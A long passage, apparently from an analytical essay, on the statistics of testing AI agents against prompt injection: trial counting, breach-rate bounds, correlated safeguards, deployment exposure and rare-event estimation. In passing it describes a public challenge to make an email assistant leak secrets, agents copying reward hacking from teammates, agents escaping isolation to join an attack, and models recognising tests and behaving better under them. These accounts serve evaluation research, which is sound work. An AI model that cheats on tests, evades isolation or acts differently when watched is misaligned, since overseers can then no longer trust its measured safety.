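More scenarios do help. If Trajectory Labs had written 720 scenarios and run each once, the bound would be 0.415% for any mixture of strong and weak scenarios, provided they were independent. Mustahsan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about benchmarks in general. With 400 runs and scores that vary five times as much between tasks as within them, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. Repeats are mainly useful for measuring how often a known weakness causes a failure, and they take much less work than writing new attacks.

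### Over 6,000 emails to one assistant

Scenarios are less clearly defined in public challenges than in the Trajectory Labs test. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes a challenge that invited anyone to email an AI assistant named Fiu and try to get it to reveal the contents of a file of secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of instructions against prompt injection. More than 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked.

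The upper bound is about 0.05% if each email counts as a trial and 0.15% if each person does. One participant sent 20 variations in four minutes, which is closer to one attempt than to 20. Under the strict rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a campaign in which the attacker bases each attempt on the one before is a single trial, and another trial means starting again with a different attacker and nothing carried over. By that rule, the challenge had at most one trial per person.

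Even 2,000 may be too many to count as independent trials. The subject lines include an emergency that calls for the secrets file and a compliance audit with a 24-hour deadline, and both use the same technique, urgency combined with borrowed authority. If the 6,000 emails contained 50 distinct techniques (an invented number) and each technique either works on Fiu or doesn't, the bound is 5.8%, more than 100 times the bound per email. Irarrázaval published a log of the attacks, so somebody could classify them to get a real count.

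The right unit depends on what is being estimated. Emails are the right unit for forecasting what happens when the same participants send more of the same mail. People are the right unit for estimating the chance that the next participant succeeds, and techniques for estimating the chance that a new kind of trick works. An operator who worries about skilled attackers mostly wants the estimate for new techniques, for which the challenge provides the least evidence.

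The emails also affected each other. At first Fiu processed them in batches, and when the first few in a batch were obvious attacks, it became more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval had to change the set-up so that Fiu read each email in a fresh context. This dependence is worse than repetition because it lowers the breach probability during the test. In an ordinary inbox, one malicious email arrives among dozens of harmless ones, and nothing makes the agent suspicious beforehand. No design effect can correct for this, because using one means assuming that the average breach probability in the test is the one the operator wants to know.

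After about 500 emails, Fiu also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". A cautious analyst might count only the emails before that point, which would give a bound of 0.6% per email, and some of those were probably processed in batches. To save money, Irarrázaval had also told Fiu not to reply, although it could. Attackers therefore learned nothing from their failures, and the record covers only single, unanswered messages. Irarrázaval was less worried about prompt injection afterwards, which seems fair for casual attacks by email, but the challenge can't support a bound of one in 2,000 for the attacks an operator is likely to face.

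### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Automated attack tools also repeat attacks. Zorz reports on a November 2026 study in which researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH compared two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

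The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tried three attacks it had not seen. The larger collection produced the weaker defence. Against the most successful attack, the model trained on PISmith's attacks failed in 19 of 40 tasks, while the one trained on RL-Hammer's failed in 11. Chance could explain much of this gap, since there were only 40 tasks and the researchers had picked them because simple attacks already worked there. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

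The researchers attribute the result at least partly to tools reusing one trick. For example, a tool that succeeds by telling the agent it has already finished the user's task tends to repeat that claim on other tasks. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers' system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacking model for finding a technique it hasn't used before.

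The study is about training, but its lesson also applies to counting attacks. A developer who reports that an agent resisted 7,000 attacks may have tested it against only a few dozen ideas. The 72 scenarios may also share a small set of techniques, because their designers tuned the attacks against a single model, Opus 4.7, and may have relied on whatever worked on it. If the scenarios contained only 12 techniques (an invented number), and each technique always worked or never did, the worst-case bound would rise from 4.1% to 22%.

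### Two safeguards on the same commands

If one safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions and another misses 20%, together they miss 2% only if they miss independently. Anthropic published one of the few data sets that allow a direct check. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Anthropic then ran auto mode's classifier (the model that decides whether to allow an action) on the same commands.

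The announcement gives the totals and the disagreements, from which the other cells follow:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier let through | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 11.0% of the commands and people missed 86.4%. If the misses were independent, both would have missed 9.5%, the product of the two rates. Both missed 110 of 1,053, or 10.4%. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through, the only ones where a second check matters.

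The gap is less than one percentage point, but there was little room for a larger one. Because the classifier missed only 11.0%, the joint miss rate could not have exceeded that even if people had approved everything it let through. An independent reviewer with the same overall catch rate would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands. The real testers stopped six, so the second check provided well under half of its expected benefit.

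Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relationship for two safeguards that check the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and r is the correlation between misses. For the classifier and the testers, r is about 0.09. The highest possible value with miss rates this unequal is only 0.14, so most readers would find 0.09 more reassuring than they should. Analysts should therefore report the joint miss rate and compare it with the product of the two miss rates and with the smaller of the two.

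If the 1,053 results were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If the vendor used only a few, a single command that looked harmless to both people and the classifier could explain the whole gap, and the study would have the same problem as the 72 scenarios.

Session length is another common cause of failures. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Two dangerous commands late in one session are therefore likely to get past the same tired person. An operator whose agents work for hours should estimate losses using the 5% rate rather than the 13.6% average.

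### Layers that share a weakness

People and classifiers work differently, so they may be less likely than two similar safeguards to miss the same actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested pairs of automated safeguards on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. They both missed the same 5.2%, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of fixed rules that matches patterns in an action's text missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

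Using judges from different companies helped only a little. Yang also found that a safeguard's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth, but the extra cases it caught were all easy ones that a set of three judges also caught.

Yang does not claim that rules and judges are independent, because there were too few data to establish it. The rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in an area they had not been written for, so they would add little protection there even if they were independent of the judge. No attacker adapted to the safeguards during the test, but someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches and then concentrate on getting it past the judge.

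Reliability engineers account for shared weaknesses by assigning the common cause its own probability. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for guardrails on generative AI, applies this method to layers that share training data, base models or infrastructure. As an invented example, suppose 1% of attacks exploit a flaw common to three safeguards, and each safeguard independently misses 10% of the rest. All three then miss about 1.1% of attacks, rather than the 0.1% found by multiplying their miss rates. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same flaw would lower the joint miss rate only to 1.01%, and adding more would never bring it below 1%. The money would be better spent on a safeguard without the flaw.

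Anthropic built both of auto mode's checks and the models they protect, so an operator can't assume that their miss rates multiply. The 720 trials tested them together, which avoids any assumption about how they combine, at least for the attacks tested.

### Agents that copy each other

Deployed agents can also influence each other, which testing one agent at a time can't detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents pick up cheating from teammates. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It was instructed not to write code aimed at the test, and to report the problem if it couldn't finish the task honestly.

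When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

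Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time even with no cheat in view, so some of the clustering in the networks may come from agents seeing the same failures rather than copying each other.

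Cheating on a faulty test is not a breach under the definition used for the 720 trials, and every task was the same kind of programming problem. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem, so the habit did not always last. The result also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of Vaid's conditions used 14 problems with six runs each. If this condition did too, the upper bound on Opus 5.5's cheating rate is between 3.5% and 19%.

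Still, the experiments show that the rate for a single agent can be a poor guide to the rate for a group, even when the model and the rules stay the same. Real incidents suggest the same. Redwood Research investigated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had worked out how to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of a model. For the invented fleet, an average of one breach a month could mean one breach in most months or hundreds in a single bad week, and the spread of losses would be very different in each case.

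### A checklist for choosing the unit

Counting repeated measurements as separate data is an old mistake, which the ecologist Hurlbert called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, collects the standard advice: analyse results at the level of the item, and be wary of the usual error estimates with fewer than about 50 independent groups. For breach tests, that advice and the cases above suggest these steps:

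- Write down what the forecast is about before counting anything. A forecast of breaches per malicious email, per attacker or per new technique needs that same unit in the test.
- Put trials that share a scenario, template or technique into one group, and sort attacks by how they work, because differences in wording prove little.
- Count a campaign as one trial if the attacker learned from earlier attempts.
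- Clear the agent's memory and context between trials. If it carries anything over, treat the whole session as one trial.
- Count breaches and trials in the same unit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts but had sampled five responses per prompt. Nobody can recover the rate per response from those figures.
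- Publish the number of breaches in each scenario. If there were none, give the bound for both extremes, such as 0.415% and 4.1%, and label any value of r in between as an assumption.
- Spend the next part of the budget on new scenarios before adding repeats.
- Run all the safeguards on the same inputs and report how often they all miss.
- If deployed agents share files, messages or memory, test them in groups and count each group as one unit.

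## Multiplying the bound by deployment exposure

The 720 clean trials give two bounds, 0.415% with runs as units and 4.1% with scenarios as units. Both are rates per hostile encounter, so the operator has to multiply them by the number of hostile encounters rather than the number of sessions.

From here on, the invented fleet completes 10 million sessions a year, and one session in 10,000 is a hostile encounter. That makes 1,000 hostile encounters a year, compared with 1,000 a month in the first example. The upper bound on expected breaches is then 4.2 a year if runs are the units, or 41 a year if scenarios are.

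For breaches that need no attacker, every session is an exposure, and the 720 trials put no limit on them.

Testing ordinary sessions would avoid the conversion but require far more sessions. Ten thousand ordinary sessions would contain about one attack. If none of those sessions ended in a breach, the bound would be 0.03% per session, or 3,000 breaches a year. The operator would need about 7.2 million sessions without a breach to lower the bound to 4.2 breaches a year, the same bound that 720 attacks provide.

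### How uncertain the exposure is

The expected number of breaches is proportional to the share of sessions that are hostile, and that share is usually a guess. All the shares in this table are invented.

| Share of sessions that are hostile | Hostile encounters a year | Bound on expected breaches, runs as units | Bound on expected breaches, scenarios as units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.42 | 4.1 |
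| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 4.2 | 41 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 42 | 408 |

The operator can replace the guess with an estimate by having people check a random sample of sessions for attacks. Suppose they check 20,000 sessions and find two attacks. The best estimate of the attack rate is 1 in 10,000 sessions, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800, which means about 120 to 3,600 hostile encounters a year.

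A bound on expected breaches has to allow for error in both p and exposure. Splitting the permitted 5% equally between them, as with grading errors, gives bounds of 0.511% on p and 3,600 on exposure. Their product is 18 breaches a year, more than four times the bound when exposure is known.

Enlarging the sample reduces the error slowly, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of attacks found. To reduce the relative standard error to 10%, the checkers would need to find about 100 attacks, which at this share means reading a million sessions. An automated scanner could cover that many, but it would miss some attacks, possibly the same ones that succeed against the agent.

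### Forecasting from the measured rate alone

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, multiplies the number of queries by the measured failure rate rather than by a bound on it. Broadwater ran each of 90 prompts from a benchmark of safety and security risks 100 times on each of several models, and a judge labelled every reply. Google's small open model Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful replies 5.36% of the time, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B 1.26% of the time. Broadwater converts these rates to 5,361 and 1,262 incidents per 100,000 queries.

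The comparison between Gemma and GPT-OSS depends heavily on what counts as a failure. When any reply that fails to refuse also counts, the forecasts are 19,504 for Gemma and 1,715 for GPT-OSS. Counting gibberish as well leaves Gemma's forecast unchanged and raises GPT-OSS's to 7,821. Gemma's forecast is therefore about 4 times GPT-OSS's under the narrowest definition, 11 times when non-refusals count, and 2.5 times when gibberish counts too.

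These forecasts are right only if all 100,000 queries resemble the test prompts, which came from a list of risks. If only one query in 10,000 resembled them, the share invented for the fleet example, Gemma would produce about half an incident per 100,000 queries. The incident counts also have no uncertainty range, although they are based on only 90 different prompts. The method fails when a test finds no breaches, because it then predicts zero incidents for any number of queries.

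Broadwater describes the multiplication as a first approximation that assumes independent events and leaves out correlated, adaptive and adversarial behaviour. The method doesn't need independence to give the right expected count, because multiplying exposure by the correct average breach probability works even when breaches cluster. Clustering does affect how well a test can measure that average and how much the actual count varies around the expected count.

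### The bound, the expected count and the actual count

The bound "at most 4.2 breaches a year, with 95% confidence" limits the expected count, which is the average over many years with the same exposure. The count in a single year can be higher. If the expected count were 4.2, the fleet would have five or more breaches in about 40% of years, and a limit on the yearly count would have to be at least eight to cover 95% of years.

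The expected count itself depends on the prior: it is 1.4 breaches a year with the uniform prior and 0.7 with the Jeffreys prior.

Predicting the actual count means allowing for two kinds of uncertainty: what p is, and how many breaches chance will produce for a given p. With the uniform prior, i.i.d. trials and i.i.d. encounters, the chance of no breach in E hostile encounters after n clean trials is

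P(no breach) = (n + 1) / (n + 1 + E)

For the fleet this is 721/1,721, or 42%. The same prior gives a 96% chance of five breaches or fewer.

Putting the expected count of 1.4 straight into the Poisson formula would give only a 25% chance of no breach. The formula treats p as known, whereas the 1.4 is an average over many low values of p, which nearly always produce a clean year, and a few high ones that produce several breaches. If p is as high as the upper bound, the chance of no breach is much smaller:

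(1 − 0.00415)^1000 = 1.6%

An operator could therefore use the same clean test to report either a 98% or a 58% chance of at least one breach. The 98% is the chance for the worst agent the bound allows, and the 58% is an average over all the agents that might have passed.

| Quantity for 1,000 hostile encounters | Runs as units | Scenarios as units |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound on the expected count | 4.2 | 41 |
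| Expected count, uniform prior | 1.4 | 14 |
| Limit that the actual count has a 95% chance of not exceeding, uniform prior | 5 | 41 |
| Chance of no breach if p equals its upper bound | 1.6% | practically zero |
| Chance of no breach, uniform prior | 42% | 6.8% |

Every row except the expected count and its bound assumes hostile encounters are independent. Suppose instead that attackers send identical emails in batches of 100, and each batch either always works or never does. The fleet then faces ten independent events a year. With p at its upper bound, the expected count is still 4.2, but the chance of a year without a breach rises from 1.6% to 96%. In the remaining 4% of years, at least 100 breaches happen at once.

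Uncertainty about exposure has a similar effect. If an operator thinks that shares of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 are equally likely, the average exposure is 3,700 hostile encounters, mostly because of the highest share. Under the uniform prior, averaging over all three shares instead of using the middle one raises the expected count from 1.4 to 5.1 but barely changes the chance of a clean year, from 42% to 45%. An operator who cares about total losses should use the average exposure rather than the middle guess.

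### What the remaining 5% of doubt can add

Multiplying 0.415% by 1,000 ignores the 5% doubt that a 95% bound leaves. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the early 1990s, when regulators were licensing Britain's Sizewell B reactor. Its emergency shutdown software had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that, since people were fairly confident of one in 10,000, one in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true.

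They worked out when that is justified. Suppose an assessor believes, with probability 1 − x, that the failure probability is no higher than y, and will say nothing more. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement. In the most pessimistic one, all the probability below y sits exactly at y, and all the probability above y sits at 1, where the system always fails. The mean failure probability is then

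(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the fleet, x is 5% and y is 0.415%, so the mean could be as high as 5.4%, or 54 breaches a year. Fifty of those breaches come from the doubt, a 5% chance that all 1,000 hostile encounters end in a breach. With scenarios as units, the mean could be as high as 8.9%, or 89 breaches a year.

Because x and y play the same role in the formula, the mean can't be shown to be lower than the doubt, x, however small y is. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who wants to treat a probability of one in 1,000 as true would need to be 99.91% confident in a bound of one in 10,000, a result they call disappointing.

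The formula requires x to be the assessor's own probability that p is above y. The 95% from the zero-breach calculation is a property of the procedure, not a probability about p. An assessor can adopt it as a personal probability, and a uniform prior gives almost the same number. But an assessor with that prior has a full probability distribution for p, with a mean of 0.139%, and so doesn't need the worst case. The worst-case figure of 5.4% is for an assessor who accepts the 95% but assumes nothing else about p.

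Even that assessor might object that an agent that always fails could not have completed 720 trials without a breach. This is correct if the trials represent deployment. The worst case makes more sense as a doubt about the test itself, because even with a clean record, the attacks may have been too weak, the graders may have missed breaches, or the agent may behave differently with real users. An assessor who gives such a flaw a 5% probability could still argue that it would not raise p to 1. If p were 5.83% given such a flaw, the rate for Codex with automatic review, the expected count would fall from 54 to 6.9.

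Choosing a higher confidence level can also lower the worst-case mean, although it raises the bound on p. At 99% confidence, the bound is 0.638% and the worst-case mean is 1.6%, or 16 breaches a year. The lowest worst-case mean that 720 clean trials can give is 1.05%, at 99.86% confidence. The conventional 95% is therefore a poor choice for an assessor who intends to use the formula. But a higher level addresses only the statistical uncertainty in the test, so it doesn't help someone who sees a 5% chance that the test is irrelevant.

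New evidence can reduce the doubt quickly. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 99% confident that a failure probability is below 0.05%. The worst-case mean is 1.05% before any testing and 0.057% after 50 demands without a failure. By the same calculation, 50 more encounters without a breach would reduce the fleet's figure from 54 breaches a year to 4.5. The new encounters have to represent real use, and someone has to judge each one correctly. The operator also can't count the original 720 trials again, because the 95% already depends on them. The worst-case mean never falls below y, however many encounters pass without a breach, unless the assessor stated some belief about lower values beforehand, for example that p might be exactly zero.

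It is safe to multiply the worst-case mean by exposure, but not to treat it as a constant breach probability. Over ten hostile encounters, a constant 5.4% breach probability gives a 57% chance of no breach. The pessimistic beliefs behind the 5.4% give 91%. This is the 95% chance that the agent is at the bound, multiplied by the 96% chance that such an agent has no breach in ten encounters. Bishop and colleagues warn against this mistake, since the most conservative beliefs for one quantity may not be the most conservative for another.

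### How many clean trials the fleet would need

An operator can also start from an acceptable number of breaches and work out the size of test required. For the 95% bound on expected breaches to be no more than one, the bound on p has to be 1/E, and the rule of three then gives

n ≈ 3E

A limit on the chance of any breach is far more demanding. To keep that chance to 5% even when p is at its upper bound, two conditions have to hold for the same p. A clean test has a probability of 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and a clean year has a probability of 95%, so (1 − p)^E = 0.95. Taking logarithms and dividing gives

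n / E = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

With the uniform prior, the formula for the chance of no breach requires only 19 trials per exposure, because it averages over the possible values of p instead of using the highest one allowed.

| Target | Clean trials per exposure | Clean trials for 1,000 encounters | Encounters that 720 clean trials would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one expected breach, at the upper bound | 3 | 2,995 | 240 |
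| At most a 5% chance of any breach, uniform prior | 19 | 18,999 | 38 |
| At most a 5% chance of any breach, at the upper bound | 58 | 58,404 | 12 |

At the fleet's rate of attacks, 240 encounters take about three months and 12 take four and a half days. If each scenario counts as one unit, the 72 clean scenarios would cover nine days for the first target and 11 hours for the strictest.

The required test size grows in proportion to exposure, so an operator who doubles the number of sessions needs twice as many clean trials to support the same bound on total losses. A developer whose agent runs in thousands of companies has much larger exposure than any one of its customers, so a number of clean trials that is enough for a customer may be far too few for the developer.

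### The limits that software engineers reached in 1993

Aircraft engineers do the same calculation with stricter targets. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this as reasonable because 1,000 aircraft over 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But they doubt that anyone could show before deployment that complex software meets the requirement.

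In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to directly test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

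Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar answer from a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A clean record of any length therefore gives even odds of another clean period of the same length. This result comes from the continuous version of the formula that gave the fleet a 42% chance of a clean year. An engineer who starts with no other knowledge has to observe a billion hours without a failure to get even odds that the next billion will also be failure-free.

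Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini show data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after every failure. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs tend to remove less risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Developers who patch an agent after each successful attack can expect the same pattern, and attackers may add to the difficulty by searching for the rare faults.

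Engineers also cannot avoid the long test by multiplying the failure rates of redundant programs. Butler and Finelli imagine separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But the true rate might be once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, and a 100-year test would probably not reveal the difference.

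Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If each test input takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.14 million years for a program that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives a single input a month. Butler and Finelli set the exception aside because flight controls are not slow, but it fits the invented fleet, which meets an attack only about once every nine hours. At an invented five minutes per trial, 100 machines could run 58,404 trials in about two days. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, and the obstacle is writing tens of thousands that differ in more than wording.

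Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe a similar change for ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging each result are trustworthy.

They also correct readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They set no such limit, and they think applying one to every system would be absurd. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much failure-free operation they can feasibly observe.

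Other critics object to using probabilities for design faults at all. Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect consider the numbers a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Defenders of existing aviation rules use the 1993 argument to claim that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, regulators are right to certify software on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that neither group can show its preferred practices are good enough without estimating how often certified systems will fail. They consider it a benefit of the method if the estimate shows little reason for confidence before deployment.

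This reply seems right for agents too. A bound of 41 expected breaches a year may be too loose to justify a release, but the operator can see from it that 72 clean scenarios are not enough evidence. A list of good practices wouldn't show that. The 1993 papers are less discouraging for agents than their titles suggest, because many operators can tolerate a few breaches a year, while an airline can't tolerate a few crashes.

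Littlewood and Strigini also consider whether a developer's past record can make up for a short test. Suppose a development method has succeeded on all n previous products. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next product is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a developer whose first eight models were safe would have a 90% chance of the ninth being safe. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs.

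### When deployment differs from the test

Every figure so far assumes that the breach probability is the same in deployment as in the test. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of real use, and said in 1993 that nobody could use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

Real prompt injection attacks may be weaker or stronger than the tested ones. Professionals wrote the 72 scenarios, while much real hostile content may be old, clumsy or aimed at a different agent. But a company with valuable data may attract attackers more skilled than the testers. If real attacks worked three times as often as the tested ones (an invented factor), the bound of 4.2 expected breaches would become 12. If they worked a third as often, it would be 1.4. The operator could not learn which factor to use by running more trials of the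 same kind.

An agent can also behave differently if it recognises a test. According to OpenAI's summary of its November 2026 safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed about equally well on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign of decline, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

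Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined the older GPT-5, the model showed in 14% of samples that it knew it was being evaluated for alignment. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* concludes that Apollo can't rule out better behaviour in its tests than in deployment. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

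If an agent never suffers a breach in a trial it recognises as a test, only the trials it fails to recognise provide evidence about deployment. For example, if it recognises half of 720 trials, 360 remain, and the bound rises from 0.415% to 0.83%, or 8.3 expected breaches a year for the fleet.

Recognition rates can be far higher than half. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI risks*, GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's older tests with a probability of 99.72%. If an agent recognised 99.72% of the 720 trials, about two would remain, and the bound would be 78%. In newer tests that simulate real deployment, the figure fell to 5.12%, close to the 5.38% of cases in which the model mistook real use for a test. At 5.12%, about 683 trials would remain, and the bound would be 0.44%.

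The assumption that recognition prevents every breach is extreme. Most of the evidence also comes from alignment tests, which examine what the model chooses to do. In a prompt injection test, an attacker has to fool the model, and a model that suspects a test may still be fooled. Fiu's growing wariness during the public email challenge suggests that suspicion makes some difference. Testers could measure the effect by placing the same attacks in realistic sessions and in obvious tests and comparing the breach rates. Ordinary sessions contain few attacks, though, so testers would have to plant them, which may itself reveal the test to the model.

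## Estimating breach rates too low to observe

By the rule of three, a tester who wants to show that an agent breaches less than once in a million hostile encounters needs three million clean trials. Several newer methods are designed to need far fewer. Some measure how close each trial came to a breach, and others make breaches more common and then correct for the increase. But these methods rely on assumptions that a simple count doesn't need.

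A simple count of breaches discards a lot of information, because a single trial without a breach looks the same whether the request succeeds one time in 100 or one time in a trillion. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When each model gave one reply per request, built from the most likely next word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, Llama had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once and Qwen 63.9%.

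### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used these hidden differences to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every test query. If the behaviour is one fixed sentence, the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token (a word or part of one) give p directly. Otherwise the tester samples many replies and counts.
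2. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). A p of 1% scores −1.53 and a p of one in a million scores −2.63.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note, for each, the share S of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through those ten points: ln S = a × score + b.
5. Set S to 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, read the score off the line and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

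The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight far enough into the tail.

Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The tenth riskiest has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 10⁻⁴, so a tester who samples one reply per query will almost certainly see no breaches. The exponent halves from −8 to −4 between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000. If the line continues, it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries would succeed 1% of the time and the riskiest of 100,000 would succeed 10% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the fit, though. If the line passed through 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴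 at 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 10% to 1.1%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close, and 34% were too low. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time, and usually by a wider margin.

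A loss estimate requires the average breach probability over all queries, which may be far below that of the riskiest query. The nearest quantity in these tests is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n replies shows the behaviour. When that chance is small, it nearly equals the expected number of breaches. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were wrong by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of 20), compared with a factor of about 300 for the baseline.

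Most of these tests also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword. Forecasts for the riskiest query were wrong by a factor of only 1.5 on average, but the test took at least a million replies.

All the forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The method was tested on deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test sets, so a forecast for billions of queries assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the tested range. The method also gives no error bars for its forecasts.

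The 720 clean trials can't support such a forecast. None of the 72 scenarios produced a breach in ten runs, so each has an estimated elicitation probability of zero and a score of minus infinity, and nobody can fit a line to those scores. Trajectory Labs would need token probabilities or many more runs per scenario. Even those wouldn't reveal a weakness confined to one scenario in a thousand, because it doesn't affect the scores of the safe scenarios.

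### Importance sampling

Importance sampling measures a rare failure by running an altered version of the model that fails more often. Each breach then receives a weight to correct for the alteration:

weight = probability of the run under the original model / probability of the run under the altered model

The estimate is the sum of the weights of all runs that end in a breach, divided by the total number of runs.

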